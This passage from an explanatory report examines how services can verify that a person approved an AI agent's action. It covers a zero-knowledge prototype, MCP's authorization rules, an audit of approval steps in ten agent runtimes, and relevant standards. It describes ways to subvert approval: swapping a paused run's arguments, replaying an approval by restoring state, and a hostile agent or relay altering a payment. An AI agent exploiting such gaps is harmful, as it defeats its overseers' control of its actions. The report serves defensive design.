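The prototype demonstrates only part of this proposal. It connects a proof to an agent and a hashed plan, but supports only one fixed policy and does not identify the policy's version in the public statement. It also leaves out the circumstances of the request, such as the level of risk. The researchers have not tested it with agents that delegate to one another, and nobody has independently audited it. Their security arguments are informal sketches, and they describe the properties they argue for as candidates. The proof method also requires users to trust an initial setup.

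The prototype's proof covers a calculation with 531 constraints, or elementary equations, whereas a standard SHA-256 calculation in this kind of proof needs tens of thousands. The prototype therefore probably computes the plan's hash outside the proof, in which case the proof is tied to a particular hash but does not establish that the hash belongs to the plan that satisfied the policy.

Speed is a smaller problem, because a person paying an invoice would hardly notice the delay. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, generating a proof took an average of 352 milliseconds after 62 milliseconds of preparation, and verification took 309 milliseconds. These times include starting the program for each step, so a service that stays running would probably be faster.

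Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández stress that a valid proof does not show that the agent's software then carried out the same request. The payment service could close this gap by verifying the proof itself and recomputing the hash from the payment it is about to make. The service would then need to know the plan, including the account number, so only the attributes could stay private.

Even a complete version would show that an action complied with a policy, not that a person approved it. A policy that limited only the amount would let a hostile agent with the secret key pay a stranger, just as a capability token with the same limit would. The policy could require the person's signature on the account number, but the payment service could check that signature without a zero-knowledge proof unless the signature had to stay secret.

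### What MCP's rules convey about the person

Most agent developers today encounter MCP's rules, which are much simpler. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times the figure at the start of the year. Automated installations inflate such counts, but the protocol is clearly in wide use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gained its first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1, in March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2025). The June 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) classified tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept tokens from an authorization server. It also required clients to specify which server each token was for, so that a malicious server could not obtain tokens meant for another.

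In November 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a way for agents to request further permissions as a task requires them. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) added stricter checks on which authority issued a response or credential, and began phasing out an older method for clients to register themselves with an authorization server. Model Context Protocol has listed only minor changes since then.

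These revisions have made it harder to steal a token or use it at the wrong server, and they let a tool server identify who logged in. In an example from the March 2025 Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, a person logs in through a browser, and the client receives a token that identifies them and lets the client act for them. Surapani and colleagues say that the token in an MCP system does not identify the human sponsor. Their claim is too strong for this example, but it is right about the task, because the token does not record what the person asked the agent to do.

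Even the person's identity is not guaranteed, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Tool servers that run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it directly should take their credentials from their environment instead. Software may also obtain a token on its own behalf, without a person logging in.

If an agent with permission to read files tries to change one, the tool server can refuse and specify the missing permission, such as "files:write". The client then requests a new token that includes the old permissions and the new one. This is better than requesting every permission at the start, but the tokens are still coarse, because the new token lets the agent change other files too.

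The payment service in the invoice example receives only the tool server's separate token. That token might identify the person if they had also logged in to the payment service, but MCP does not require the tool server to pass on the person's instruction, an action digest or a signature. A payment service that needs the person's approval has to obtain it through another protocol.

### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

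Agent runtimes, the software developers use to build and run agents, usually ask for approval before an action but do not give the endpoint evidence of the answer. Kodathala and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 of 21 production systems relied on some form of approval while the agent was running. They then audited ten runtimes.

The researchers tested nine of the ten systems, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google's Agent Development Kit, with small programs that used a stand-in for the language model. They reviewed the released code of the tenth, OpenClaw. One of the nine, smolagents, had no built-in approval step. For two others, they examined two approval methods each.

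A review of the programming interfaces of ten runtimes found none that produced a signed approval record that a third party could verify. The runtimes stored an approval as an unsigned value in the record of the agent's run. An endpoint that received this value could not tell whether it came from a person or from the orchestrator.

The researchers could test eight approval methods to see whether an approval stayed attached to its action. Three passed, one passed only partly, and four let another party or piece of software change the action after approval. In LangGraph and Agno, someone with access to the paused run could replace the arguments before it resumed. The OpenAI Agents SDK did not continue when the arguments had changed. In five cases, restoring an earlier state of the run let the same approval work twice.

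The first finding rests on the researchers' judgment, while the others come from tests. None of the findings covers every way of using these runtimes, since a careful developer could add signatures or store approvals elsewhere. The audit also leaves out Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, three widely used coding tools, because the researchers wrote test procedures but did not run them. It therefore shows what developers get by default from these ten runtimes, but little about the most popular finished products.

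### Adopted standards and drafts

An endpoint's developer also cannot simply adopt a standard for how a person approves an agent's action. Surapani and colleagues reviewed the documents as they stood on 16 August 2026 and found no standard, or combination of standards that work together, that covered the whole problem.

| Document | Standing on 16 August 2026 | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and its extensions for delegation and detailed permissions | Adopted IETF standards | Tokens limited to one service, which can describe a specific action |
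| Verifiable Credentials | Adopted recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium | Signed statements about identity and delegation |
| OAuth 2.1 | Draft from an IETF working group | Stricter rules for obtaining tokens |
| WIMSE | Drafts from an IETF working group | Identity of the software making a request |
| AIMS | Individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted | Agent identity, delegation and audit |
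| MCP authorization | The MCP project's own specification | Tokens for tool servers |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Framework from the US standards institute, NIST | General expectations about audits |
| Concept paper on agents | Early paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre | A list of gaps |

MCP's authorization builds on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft that the working group planned to submit for approval in December 2026. AIMS covers more of the problem than any other document in the review. It implies that something should check each action but doesn't specify how.

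NIST's concept paper identifies two gaps, weak audit trails and a lack of proof of who authorized an action. It calls for logs that agents cannot alter, but it neither requires anyone to build them nor defines a format that a payment service could check.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper on agent identity in 2025. According to Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, the paper finds that adapting existing protocols will not be enough and proposes new building blocks. A white paper can influence later standards, but developers cannot test a product for compliance with it.

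The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests may be the most useful adopted standard here. It lets an application request a token for a payment of 480 euros to a specific account instead of one for payments in general. If the authorization server showed the person those details directly, a hostile relay could not change them afterwards without the payment service detecting the change. Surapani and colleagues point out that the parties still need a shared vocabulary for such details, and no standard translates a person's request into it.

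### What existing services would have to change

Most online services already check every request, but they accept any valid bearer token that permits the action. Large cloud platforms check more thoroughly but have the same gap. On Amazon's Bedrock Agents, according to Surapani and colleagues, every call passes through Amazon's access-control system, which can attribute the call to the agent's assigned role but has no information about the person the agent is working for. When one agent calls another, it uses its role's permissions rather than a narrower set derived from what the user delegated. The researchers based this assessment on Amazon's documentation and did not audit a working installation.

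To check a person's approval, a service would have to register the person's public key, recompute action digests and record which approvals it had accepted. These changes are moderate for a payment company that controls its own software, but harder for a company whose old database or accounting system accepts only a password or token.

The service would also have to stop accepting a token alone for the protected actions. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the tool server could leave out the approval and send the altered payment with the server's ordinary token. But refusing requests that carry only a token would break existing applications that cannot ask a person for a signature, such as a payroll program that runs overnight.

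The payment service could make the change gradually by letting each customer require signatures for chosen actions, such as payments to new payees. The requirement would have to apply to every request for those actions on the account, however it arrived. If it applied only to tokens labelled as belonging to agents, a thief could use a stolen session token instead, as the attacker did at Mittwald.

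Payment companies have more reason than most to make these changes, because the European rule on dynamic linking already applies to many of their transactions and AP2 gives them a common format.

Many customers could not yet supply the evidence either. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28 percent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Until services change, an organisation can put a gateway in front of them and make sure no other component holds a working credential. The services need no new software, but they will still carry out whatever a compromised gateway sends.
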